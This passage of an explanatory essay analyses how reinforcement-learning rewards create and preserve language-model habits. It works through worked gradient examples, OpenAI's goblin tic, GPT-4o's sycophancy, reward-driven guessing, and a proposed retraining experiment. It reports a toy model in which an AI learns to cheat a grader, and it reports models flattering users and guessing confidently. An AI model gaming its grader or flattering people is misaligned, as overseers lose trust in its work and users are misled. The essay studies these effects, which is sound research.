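A small increase in z_k raises π_k at the rate π_k(1 − π_k) and lowers each other probability π_i at the rate π_i π_k. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the average:

∂r̄/∂z_k = π_k r_k − π_k(π_1 r_1 + … + π_n r_n) = π_k(r_k − r̄)

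The gradient on a behavior's logit is therefore the behavior's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward.

Suppose a model does A in a tenth of its answers and B in the rest, and A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.6. The average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Advantage | +0.36 | −0.04 |
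| Gradient on the logit | +0.036 | −0.036 |
| Probability after one step of size 1 | about 0.107 | about 0.893 |

B becomes less frequent even though it earns a reward of 0.6 every time, because the alternative earns more. If the alternative had earned 0.3, B would have become more frequent. Whether a score reinforces a habit therefore depends on what the other answers to the same prompts earned as well as on the score itself.

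A real program can't calculate the average over every possible answer, so it samples some answers and learns from those. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the formula for the change after one sampled answer. In the example, if the model does A, the logit of A rises by 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324. If it does B, the logit of A rises by only 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, because B's score was slightly below average. Since A occurs a tenth of the time, the expected rise is 0.0324 + 0.0036 = 0.036, as before. Nine tenths of that rise comes from the times the model does A.

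### The resemblance to evolution

Evolutionary theorists describe natural selection with the *replicator equation*. If a variant makes up a share x_k of a population and has fitness r_k, its share changes at the rate

x_k(r_k − r̄)

This is the same expression as the gradient above. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved a connection between evolution and a model of learning that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In a simple version, each payoff raises the probability of the choice that produced it, in proportion to the payoff. When the steps become very small and frequent, this learning follows the replicator equation. According to a working-paper version, this holds only under certain conditions, and otherwise a second effect, "probability matching", also influences the learning.

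Language-model training does not follow the equation exactly. In evolution the expression gives the change in a variant's share, while in a policy gradient it gives the change in a logit. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that converting logits to probabilities brings in the behavior's probability a second time. In the example, A's share initially grows at a rate of 0.036 under the replicator equation but at about 0.0065 under the policy gradient. Reward training still selects behavior by its consequences, but it spreads initially rare behaviors especially slowly.

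### Behavior that never occurs

A behavior with zero probability has zero gradient, however much reward it would have earned. The softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has much the same effect in practice. A response with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in 100,000 rollouts. Li's formula shows that its logit can still rise a little when other responses score below average, but the rise doesn't depend on what the response itself would have earned.

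A grader's preference for a behavior therefore does not fully explain why a model has it. The model must also have produced that behavior during training, or one similar enough for the reward to carry over. Trainers can reach behaviors far from the model's current ones in stages, as the experimenter with the pigeon could by gradually raising the required height, because each round of training makes new variants common enough to occur and be scored in the next.

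The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to show how chance and starting points affect what an AI system learns. The system can do its tasks honestly, which succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, which always passes and earns 1. When cheating starts out rare, the system first learns to work honestly, then turns to cheating with enough further training. If it learns from small samples and takes large steps, runs from the same starting point can end up in different places, depending on which answers it happens to give early on. Geodesic cautions that this doesn't prove that real language models behave the same way. The toy model does show why finding no cheating at one checkpoint is poor evidence that the grader doesn't favor cheating.

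### Why a habit can survive the loss of its reward

Suppose that a model is trained for a period in which flattery earns a reward of 1 and candor earns 0.6, and that it ends up flattering users in 90 percent of its answers and being candid in the rest. The developers then correct the grader so that both earn 0.6. Because the average reward is now also 0.6, both advantages are zero and so is the expected update, and the model goes on flattering users 90 percent of the time.

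A clinician would expect extinction here, but a child's hitting takes effort, may hurt, and uses time the child could spend on something with its own reinforcer. A model's flattery has no such disadvantages unless the grader deducts points for it. To reduce the flattery, the developers have to score it lower than candor. If flattery received 0 and candor still received 0.6, for example, the average would be 0.06 and the gradient on flattery would be −0.054. Developers might describe either change as "no longer rewarding flattery", but only the second makes flattery less likely.

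In practice, the rate of flattery might not stay at exactly 90 percent. Random sampling can move it up or down. Many training programs also penalize the policy for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which could slowly bring flattery back to its old level.

A habit can even spread when it earns no more than the best alternative. Suppose that 60 percent of answers are flattering, 30 percent are candid and 10 percent are muddled, and that muddled answers earn 0 while the others earn 1. Flattery has the same advantage as candor but twice the probability, so its gradient is twice as large. After one step of size 1, the shares are 61.4, 29.8 and 8.8 percent. Candid answers become slightly less common even though they earned the highest possible score. Under the replicator equation, flattery and candor would have grown by the same proportion.

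*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves the general result for an idealized version of training with very small steps. If some behaviors earn less than the maximum reward, they eventually disappear, and among the behaviors that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more common one to a less common one keeps growing. Differences in reward therefore explain why the worse behaviors disappear, but a model may end up with one of several equally rewarded behaviors only because that behavior was already the most common when reward training began.

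Even when a grader clearly prefers the alternative, training may take a long time to change a settled habit. Suppose candor earns 1 and flattery 0.6. If 10 percent of answers are candid, one step raises that share to about 10.7 percent, as in the first example. If only 1 percent are candid, the same step raises the share to about 1.008 percent. Hennes and colleagues tested this weakness in a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy-gradient player learned to play heads and then adapted slowly. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. With another algorithm, Hedge, the shortfall stayed constant.

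So if flattery continues after developers change the grader, the old grader may still have helped cause it.

### Habits that spread without being rewarded

A habit can also become more common because it tends to occur with something the grader rewards. Suppose a grader gives 1 to playful answers and 0 to plain ones, and half of the model's answers are playful. The model also has a verbal tic, such as the frequent mentions of goblins that OpenAI investigated in its models. The tic occurs in 50 percent of playful answers and 10 percent of plain ones.

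| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Reward | Share after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with the tic | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Playful, without it | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Plain, with the tic | 5% | 0 | near 0 |
| Plain, without it | 45% | 0 | near 0 |

Answers with the tic earn an average of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, and answers without it earn 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36. The tic itself does not affect the reward, since all playful answers earn 1 and all plain answers earn 0, with or without it. Comparing the two averages without separating playful answers from plain ones would wrongly suggest that the grader rewards the tic.

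In the last column, the four kinds of answer are separate behaviors with their own logits. As the plain answers disappear, the share of all answers containing the tic rises from 30 to 50 percent. It stops there because playful answers with and without the tic started out equally common. If 60 percent of the playful answers had contained the tic at the start, its share would have risen above 60 percent, because small leads grow among equally rewarded behaviors.

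The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Moore explains the difference with his birds. If the birds whose beaks could crack the remaining seed also tended to have red feathers, red feathers would become common too. There would be selection *of* red feathers, but selection *for* only the beaks, because the beaks helped the birds survive. Similarly, the training in the example selects for playfulness. The tic has a reinforcement history but no function, because it is a *by-product*, a feature that spreads alongside a rewarded one without contributing to the reward.

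Barzdukas and colleagues produced a by-product in a real language model. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters who answered multiple-choice questions. Alice answered correctly when a question carried the label "Distribution: A" and refused when it carried the label "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. Each character began by giving its name. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions with the A label and did not reward either name.

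The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on those labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. When the researchers used the B label in training instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob. The name and the refusals had both spread even though neither was rewarded. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had deliberately tied the name to the correct answers.

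A model's reasons for acting could spread in the same way. Graders usually score only what a model produces, so two internal processes that lead to the same answers earn the same reward. In another toy model, Geodesic gave an AI system two motives that worked equally well in training but led to different actions elsewhere. The runs looked the same throughout training, but behavior outside training depended on which motive had been more common at the start. A reward history may thus explain why a model does a task well without explaining what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve by doing it.

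### Differences from animals

An animal in an experiment also arrives with behavior that nobody there has reinforced, as the raccoons that cleaned coins did. But natural selection presumably favored food-cleaning for its effects, while a language model may have a habit only because it was common in the text it imitated. The experiment with Alice and Bob shows how imitation and reward combine. The original model used neither name. Imitation raised Alice to about half of the answers, and reward produced the rest of the increase. The model's reward history therefore explains only the second increase. The philosopher Patrick Butlin considers the difference between reinforcement and supervised learning important for whether a system has goals.

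The calculations above assume that the program can change each logit separately. In a real network, the same weights affect the answers to every prompt, so an update for one kind of question can change the answers to others. The network's structure determines how the answers actually change, so the result can differ from the change Li's formulas describe. In one experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a model trained on three groups of tasks learned to refuse three other groups. In another, a model trained on tasks dated 2025 did poorly on tasks dated 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks.

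People and pigeons also carry habits from one setting to another, but the problem is worse when studying an AI model, because a company may train it on thousands of unrelated kinds of task. A habit that appears in medical conversations may have been rewarded in coding. The essay *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* presents a mathematical model of such transfer, in which more varied training favors reasoning patterns that carry over between tasks, provided that they also help the system earn reward. The essay describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic, and its mathematical model is not suitable for predicting what a particular AI model will do.

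A rat sees and tastes its food, but a language model usually doesn't observe its reward. The training program receives the score and changes the weights after the rollout has ended. This leaves no obvious place for Baum's induction, because the reward isn't an event that the model could respond to. It also leaves no place for hunger. A reward does lose its effect as the average rises, a little like food for an animal that is getting full, but this follows from the calculation, and the model need not be in any state that resembles fullness. Once A makes up 90 percent of the answers in the first example, the average reward is 0.96, and a score of 1 is only 0.04 above it.

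Because the score stays outside the model, a history of reward is weaker evidence that the model expects reward than it would be for a rat. The same essay on scaling laws points out that a model could learn actions that earn high reward without representing reward at all. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task. A model may still learn from text that graders exist and reason about what they reward, but showing this would require separate evidence.

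The biggest difference comes after release, when the model's weights are fixed. A child's behavior declines if its consequences stop reinforcing it, but a released model can keep giving the same flattering answer, whether users praise it or ignore it, without any change in its policy. Users' reactions may change what it says later in the same conversation, because they become part of its input, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. The model's flattery therefore doesn't need the ongoing reinforcement a clinician would look for when asking what maintains a child's behavior.

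In a 2025 post on the blogs of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), a behavior analyst warned that AI systems may not follow the same principles as animals and suggested basic experiments to find out. One would test whether an AI system pauses after each reward when it has to make a fixed number of responses to earn the next. But if the experimenter hands out points in a chat with a released model, the test shows only how the model responds to text about points. To study how reward shapes the model's policy, the experimenter has to train it.

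If a company later trains a released model on people's ratings of its answers, the answers then have consequences that can select the model's behavior, perhaps months after it gave them. If the new grader scores flattery and candor equally, flattery learned from an earlier grader may remain unchanged. Because a habit can outlast the grader that produced it, someone looking for its function may have to search the records of an earlier model.

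## Tracing a model's habit through its training record

A clinician rarely has a full record of how a child's behavior developed, including each blow and what the teacher did next, so the clinician has to recreate the suspected contingency in a treatment room. An AI company, by contrast, can keep the rollouts from training, the scores from each reward signal and a series of checkpoints. If reward produced a habit, these records may still include the episodes in which it did so.

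### Steps of the analysis

Analysts first need a definition that lets them count the habit. A program can search a million answers for the word "goblin", although someone still has to exclude the answers about fantasy games. Flattery is harder to count because "That's a thoughtful question" may be flattery or a fair remark. Raters therefore need written rules and a check on how often they agree, just as observers in a clinic do.

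The analysts then look for the models, system prompts and kinds of task in which the habit is most common. They can use these clusters to decide where to search, but a cluster is weak evidence about the cause, since a habit may be common under some prompt just because the prompt includes instructions to behave that way.

Next they compare the scores of rollouts with and without the habit, one task at a time. Suppose a model writes 100 fairy tales for one prompt and 100 answers to a question about taxes. The grader gives every fairy tale 0.9 and every tax answer 0.5, whatever words they contain.

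| | With "goblin" | Without "goblin" |
|---|---|---|
| Fairy tale | 80 answers, each scoring 0.9 | 20 answers, each scoring 0.9 |
| Tax question | 5 answers, each scoring 0.5 | 95 answers, each scoring 0.5 |
| Average over both tasks | 0.88 | 0.57 |

Across all tasks combined, the answers with goblins score 0.31 higher, but within each task the difference is zero, so goblins would give an answer no advantage with this grader.

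Companies often combine several reward signals, so the analysts have to repeat the comparison for each one. If one signal favors the habit and another penalizes it, the total may hide both effects. Finally, they measure how common the habit is at successive checkpoints. If it was as common before reinforcement learning as after, reward did not make it common.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an analysis of this kind. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked to include both words in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially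 alarming. It does not give the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

The creatures became hard to miss a few months later with GPT-5.4, especially among users who chose ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

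OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This argument is weak because slang also spreads unevenly. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a language blog post, links the words to the casual style of the social network Tumblr, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. A prompt that asks for playful language might bring out such slang even if no reward had reinforced it, and OpenAI accepted that the prompt explained part of the quirkiness.

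The comparison of scores is better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that contained neither. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to come out positive or negative, 16 or more would be positive in about one audit in 75. OpenAI also picked this signal from among others, which makes a chance result more likely. But the cluster in user traffic had already pointed to Nerdy, so chance is not a good explanation.

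OpenAI then tracked mentions of the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from Nerdy training to everything else.

### Whether the reward favored the word itself

In its account, OpenAI first writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors with creatures such as goblins, which makes the metaphors a rewarded behavior with a function. In a later list of steps, OpenAI instead writes that playful style earned the reward and that some of the rewarded examples happened to contain these metaphors. In that case, the metaphors could be a by-product of playfulness.

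The comparison of scores can't decide between the two. OpenAI compared outputs as the model happened to write them, without controlling which ones contained the word "goblin". An answer with a goblin in it is probably also more whimsical than the others, or longer, or more metaphorical. Restricting the comparison to one task removes differences between tasks but leaves all the differences between answers. A classroom observer who finds that attention usually follows when a child hits has much the same problem.

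If OpenAI still has the grader, a simple test could show whether it favors the word "goblin". Someone could take the stored answers, replace "a little goblin in your code" with "a little gadget in your code", change nothing else, and score both versions. If the goblin version scores higher, the grader favors the word; if the scores are the same, it favors something else about the answers. OpenAI reports no such test. Even a clear result would only describe the grader, and it would take controlled retraining to show that the grader's preference made the model's habit more frequent.

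### The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, so the reward does not directly explain the goblins in other answers. The two rates grew in parallel, which could mean either that the habit transferred or that both increases had a common cause. In a hypothetical case, the share of answers with goblins triples from 4 to 12 percent under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05 to 0.15 percent without it. Nerdy training might have changed weights that both conditions share, or another reward that applied everywhere might have favored colorful metaphors and tripled both rates by itself. The main reason to prefer transfer is that the Nerdy signal stood out in the audit, but OpenAI has not published the results for the other signals.

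An experiment prompted by the goblin case makes transfer more believable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 small language models, each to produce one of four behaviors under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested them under other prompts. One of the behaviors was saying "goblin". Models trained to do this under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did it almost regardless of the test prompt. With some of the more distinctive training prompts, the behavior mostly stayed confined to the training prompt. In general, a behavior spread further if the training prompt left the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly the behavior was confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for one family of models and 0.59 for the other.

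Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples here, with no reward, so they did not reproduce what OpenAI had done. But their result suggests how to read OpenAI's two figures together. A playful persona is presumably some way from the default, and most of the goblin mentions, in absolute terms, did stay within that persona. The small number outside it grew at the same pace.

OpenAI describes a second route. Companies reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. Once goblins were common in rollouts, some of those rollouts ended up among the examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit by imitating this material, even if no grader had ever favored a goblin during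 its own training, in which case the rewards behind the habit would have been given to an earlier model.

### What happened after the remedies

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking began using creature words less often. This removed a cue, because users could no longer select the prompt under which the model talked most about goblins. The drop would have occurred whether or not reward had created the habit.

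GPT-5.5 is a more informative case. It never had a Nerdy setting after release, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 having started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

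OpenAI removed the reward signal from training and also filtered out data containing creature words. Both steps make sense for getting rid of the goblins, but they are nearly useless for testing whether the reward caused them, because the filter could reduce the goblins by itself. If a later model has no goblins, it will be unclear whether the reward had mattered. If some remain, OpenAI can again point to older training data, as it did with GPT-5.5. That may well be true, but it means neither outcome would count against the theory.

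OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist searched one person's chat history and found "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o from November 2024, then frequently in March and April 2025, with "goblin" first appearing in late March. One person's chats can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the models used these words before the rise that OpenAI measured, so the reward may have strengthened an existing habit. Ace Linguist wonders whether the models picked up the words from Tumblr and Reddit text, but has no record of the training data to check.

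People outside OpenAI had little chance of finding the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts to get goblins out of five GPT models, made a day after the anti-goblin instruction drew attention on social media. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In 50 short conversations about fantasy and adventure without a system prompt, goblins came up twice. The writer took this as evidence against a reward in training, but conceded after OpenAI published its account that another commentator, who had blamed enthusiastic raters, seemed to have been right. The tests lacked the cue for the habit, because they mostly invited the models to talk about creatures, while the habit was to bring creatures into playful talk about other things. The testing site Arena confirmed that the creatures were there by counting words in its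 own traffic, but that traffic contained no reward scores, so the explanation involving raters was still only a good guess.

### GPT-4o's flattery and the thumbs-up signal

The public evidence about GPT-4o's flattery is much more limited. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's standard test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's account gives no rate of flattery from before or after the update.

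The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first diagnosis, published on April 29, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. By May 2, OpenAI suspected that the thumbs-up signal, memory changes, fresher data and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. The model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

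To illustrate the proposed mechanism with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the ratings signal gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering answer 1.

| Weight of the ratings signal | Weight of the primary signal | Candid answer earns | Flattering answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

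The primary signal scores candor higher than flattery by the same margin throughout. But training makes flattery more frequent once the ratings signal has more than about 44 percent of the weight.

To show that something like this happened, OpenAI would have to take stored rollouts on the same prompts, have people or a model mark the flattering ones, and compare their scores under each signal, as it later did for goblins. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so if it kept those models, it could also measure how much each one flatters. It has published neither comparison. It observed that a model flattered people after an update that included several changes, and it inferred the role of the ratings from the general fact that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment.

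It is also unclear when OpenAI began using the suspected reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, read the May account as describing the first use of thumbs ratings as an additional reward, and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The April statement mentions such ratings as one way OpenAI teaches its models and does not suggest that this was new. The date matters because a signal already in use for a year could hardly explain a sudden change unless its weight had changed.

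As with the goblins, several remedies came at the same time. OpenAI restored the old model and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced changes to training techniques and system prompts, along with new guardrails for honesty.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Language models often give a confident false answer where "I don't know" would be better. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to grading. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading.

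If a company uses a grader like this in reinforcement learning, its effect on the policy can be calculated from the advantage formula. Suppose a model guesses on a question half the time and says "I don't know" the other half, and a fifth of its guesses are right. Guesses score 0.2 on average and abstentions score 0, so the overall average is 0.1 and guessing has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guesses score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, the overall average is −0.3, and guessing has an advantage of −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3. With a penalty of L points per error, guessing has a positive advantage only if the probability p that a guess is right is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

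Kalai and colleagues examined the scoring of ten influential benchmarks, the public tests on which companies compare their models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer with some false statements in it.

However, a benchmark does not grade a model's answers during training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes an indirect influence, in which developers choose data, algorithms and finished models with benchmark scores in mind. This is also a form of selection, but developers select among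 models and methods, whereas reinforcement learning selects among a single model's answers. Neither version includes an audit of training rewards. There is therefore good evidence about how benchmarks score a guess, but how that scoring reaches the model is an inference with no training record to support it.

The journal version also reports figures that complicate this account. The researchers asked two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with a statement that only correct answers earn credit.

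| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, scoring stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the question-only version, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it is wrong more than three times as often, which illustrates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticize. But GPT-5-mini, the newer model, declined to answer 24 times as often, although the industry was still using the same kinds of benchmark. Something in its training must have outweighed the incentive from leaderboards, and only OpenAI's records could show what. Adding one sentence to the prompt then nearly eliminated these abstentions without changing the model's weights. A count of how often a model guesses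 is therefore of little use unless the analyst also records any scoring information in the prompt.

According to Kalai and colleagues, a model first acquires false answers in pretraining, when it learns to imitate text in which many facts appear only once. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in that text, the pretrained model should invent an answer for at least about a fifth of birthdays. Later grading can't explain where these guesses came from, but it may preserve them, much as a teacher who stops the lesson whenever a child hits his head can preserve a habit that began with an earache.

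### Explanations that do not mention wants

None of these accounts requires an assumption about what the model is trying to do. The goblin explanation requires only outputs that varied, a signal that scored some of them higher, and updates that changed shared weights. The flattery explanation requires only two reward signals and a change in their relative influence. People find it natural to add assumptions about goals. *The goblins are the paperclips* compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips regardless of the consequences, and describes the Nerdy reward as a "narrow goal" for which creature metaphors were the "shortcut".

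OpenAI measured nothing that corresponds to such a goal, and one of its findings is hard to reconcile with the idea. The model also mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy condition, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. If it mentioned goblins in order to score well with that grader, and could tell the conditions apart, it would have had no reason to mention them there. Leakage through shared weights or recycled examples could explain those mentions without such a goal.

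The mathematics used to explain guessing introduces the language of wants. Kalai and colleagues prove what a test-taker should do if it has beliefs about the right answer and knows how the test is scored. Their proof doesn't show that a language model has such beliefs or acts on them. The calculation with advantages explains the same habit with fewer assumptions. It relies on some guesses being right and "I don't know" never earning a point.

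## Testing a suspected reward by retraining with and without it

A company's training records may show that flattering answers scored well, but they can't show whether the model would have flattered people less under different scores. To test this, developers can train several copies of a checkpoint from before they introduced the suspected reward, each under different rewards, and compare the results. This is the nearest equivalent of a functional analysis, and in one respect it is better, because a clinician can't send a boy back to the start of the school year and give him a teacher who never stops the lesson.

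Starting from the finished model would be a mistake, because a habit can outlast the reward that produced it.

### The four arms

Suppose a grader calculates reward by adding up several components, and developers suspect that one of them, a signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, has taught the model to praise bad ideas. To test this, they train copies of the same checkpoint in four groups, or *arms*.

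| Arm | Reward during training | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All components | Whether this training produces the habit |
| Removed | All components except the ratings | Whether the habit depends on the ratings |
| Shuffled | All components, with the ratings dealt out at random among answers to the same prompt | Whether the ratings have to depend on the answer |
| Alone | Only the ratings | Whether the ratings are enough |

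They also measure the habit in the checkpoint before any of this training, as a baseline.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt. The two that praise the user get ratings of 1, and the two that don't get 0. The training program then shuffles the four ratings among the answers at random. Each answer now gets 0.5 on average, whatever it contains, so the ratings no longer favor praise. One shuffle in six will still give both 1s to the praising answers, so the program has to reshuffle for every prompt to let these chance results average out. A clinician does something similar by giving a child breaks on a schedule, whether or not the child hits himself.

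The removed arm isn't a sufficient test by itself, because removing the ratings also changes the influence of the other reward components. Many training programs rescale the total scores for each prompt to a standard spread. If another component favors candor, it will count for more once the ratings are gone, and praise might become rarer for that reason. In the shuffled arm, the ratings still add to the spread, so the other components keep roughly their original influence.

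The untrained checkpoint also can't replace the shuffled arm, because even random rewards can change a model. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, by 21.4 points on a standard set of math problems, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. Some point to a feature of the training algorithm that may favor what the model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had probably seen the test problems before. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen could fill in the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model could do so for fewer than 4 percent.

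Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

| Which checkpoint wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
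|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The same rewards for the same answers had different effects on different checkpoints. This is a good reason to start every arm from the same checkpoint, and to be careful about applying the result to another model.

### Repeated runs and equal training

Each average in that table comes from 16 runs, and the runs varied widely. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, but one of its runs rose from 13.5 to 80 percent. A team that trained only one copy might have reported a very large effect or none.

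Developers therefore need several runs per arm, each with a different random seed, and should treat the run as the unit of evidence. Ten thousand answers from one trained copy measure that copy precisely but don't show how the next copy would turn out. Suppose each arm has three runs, and every run in one arm shows more of the habit than every run in the other. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two arms of three, and two of them separate the runs this completely, so chance alone would produce this result one time in ten. With five runs per arm, it would do so one time in 126.

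The arms should also receive the same amount of training, as they did in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They gave two OpenAI models the same data for 95 percent of the training. For the other 5 percent, one model continued with standard data while the other trained on health conversations with rewards for beneficial behavior, such as truthfulness. The second model did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. In a broader version covering many subjects, the specially trained model beat its baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations. But the models in each pair differed in both their conversations and their rewards, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from the rewards. Shuffling the new rewards among answers to the same conversations would have helped separate the effect of the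 rewards from that of the conversations.

### Reading an invented result

Suppose the developers train five copies in each arm and get the following average rates of undeserved praise, with runs in the same arm differing by at most a point or two.

| Arm | Answers with undeserved praise |
|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 2% |
| Original | 12% |
| Removed | 3% |
| Shuffled | 3% |
| Alone | 14% |

The original training raises the rate of praise by ten percentage points, and removing the ratings eliminates nine of them. Giving the copies the same ratings in random order also eliminates those nine points, so the ratings must depend on the answer to have this effect. Training with the ratings alone is enough to produce the increase. The rate in that arm is 14 percent, which may mean that the other components slightly discourage praise, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

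Other results would need other explanations. In each row below, the baseline is again 2 percent.

| Original | Removed | Shuffled | Alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7% | 7% | 8% | The ratings reinforce praise, and so does another component |
| 12% | 11% | 11% | 14% | The ratings can reinforce praise, but another component would have produced it anyway |
| 12% | 3% | 3% | 3% | The ratings reinforce praise only in combination with another component |
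| 12% | 12% | 12% | 2% | The ratings play no part |
| 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | Either several components reinforce praise, or any training on these prompts produces it |

To decide between the two explanations in the last row, the developers could shuffle the total score. If praise still rose to 12 percent, it would have no function in this training. The same would be true if the baseline had been 12 percent and praise had stayed there in every arm, but then the habit would have come from an earlier stage.

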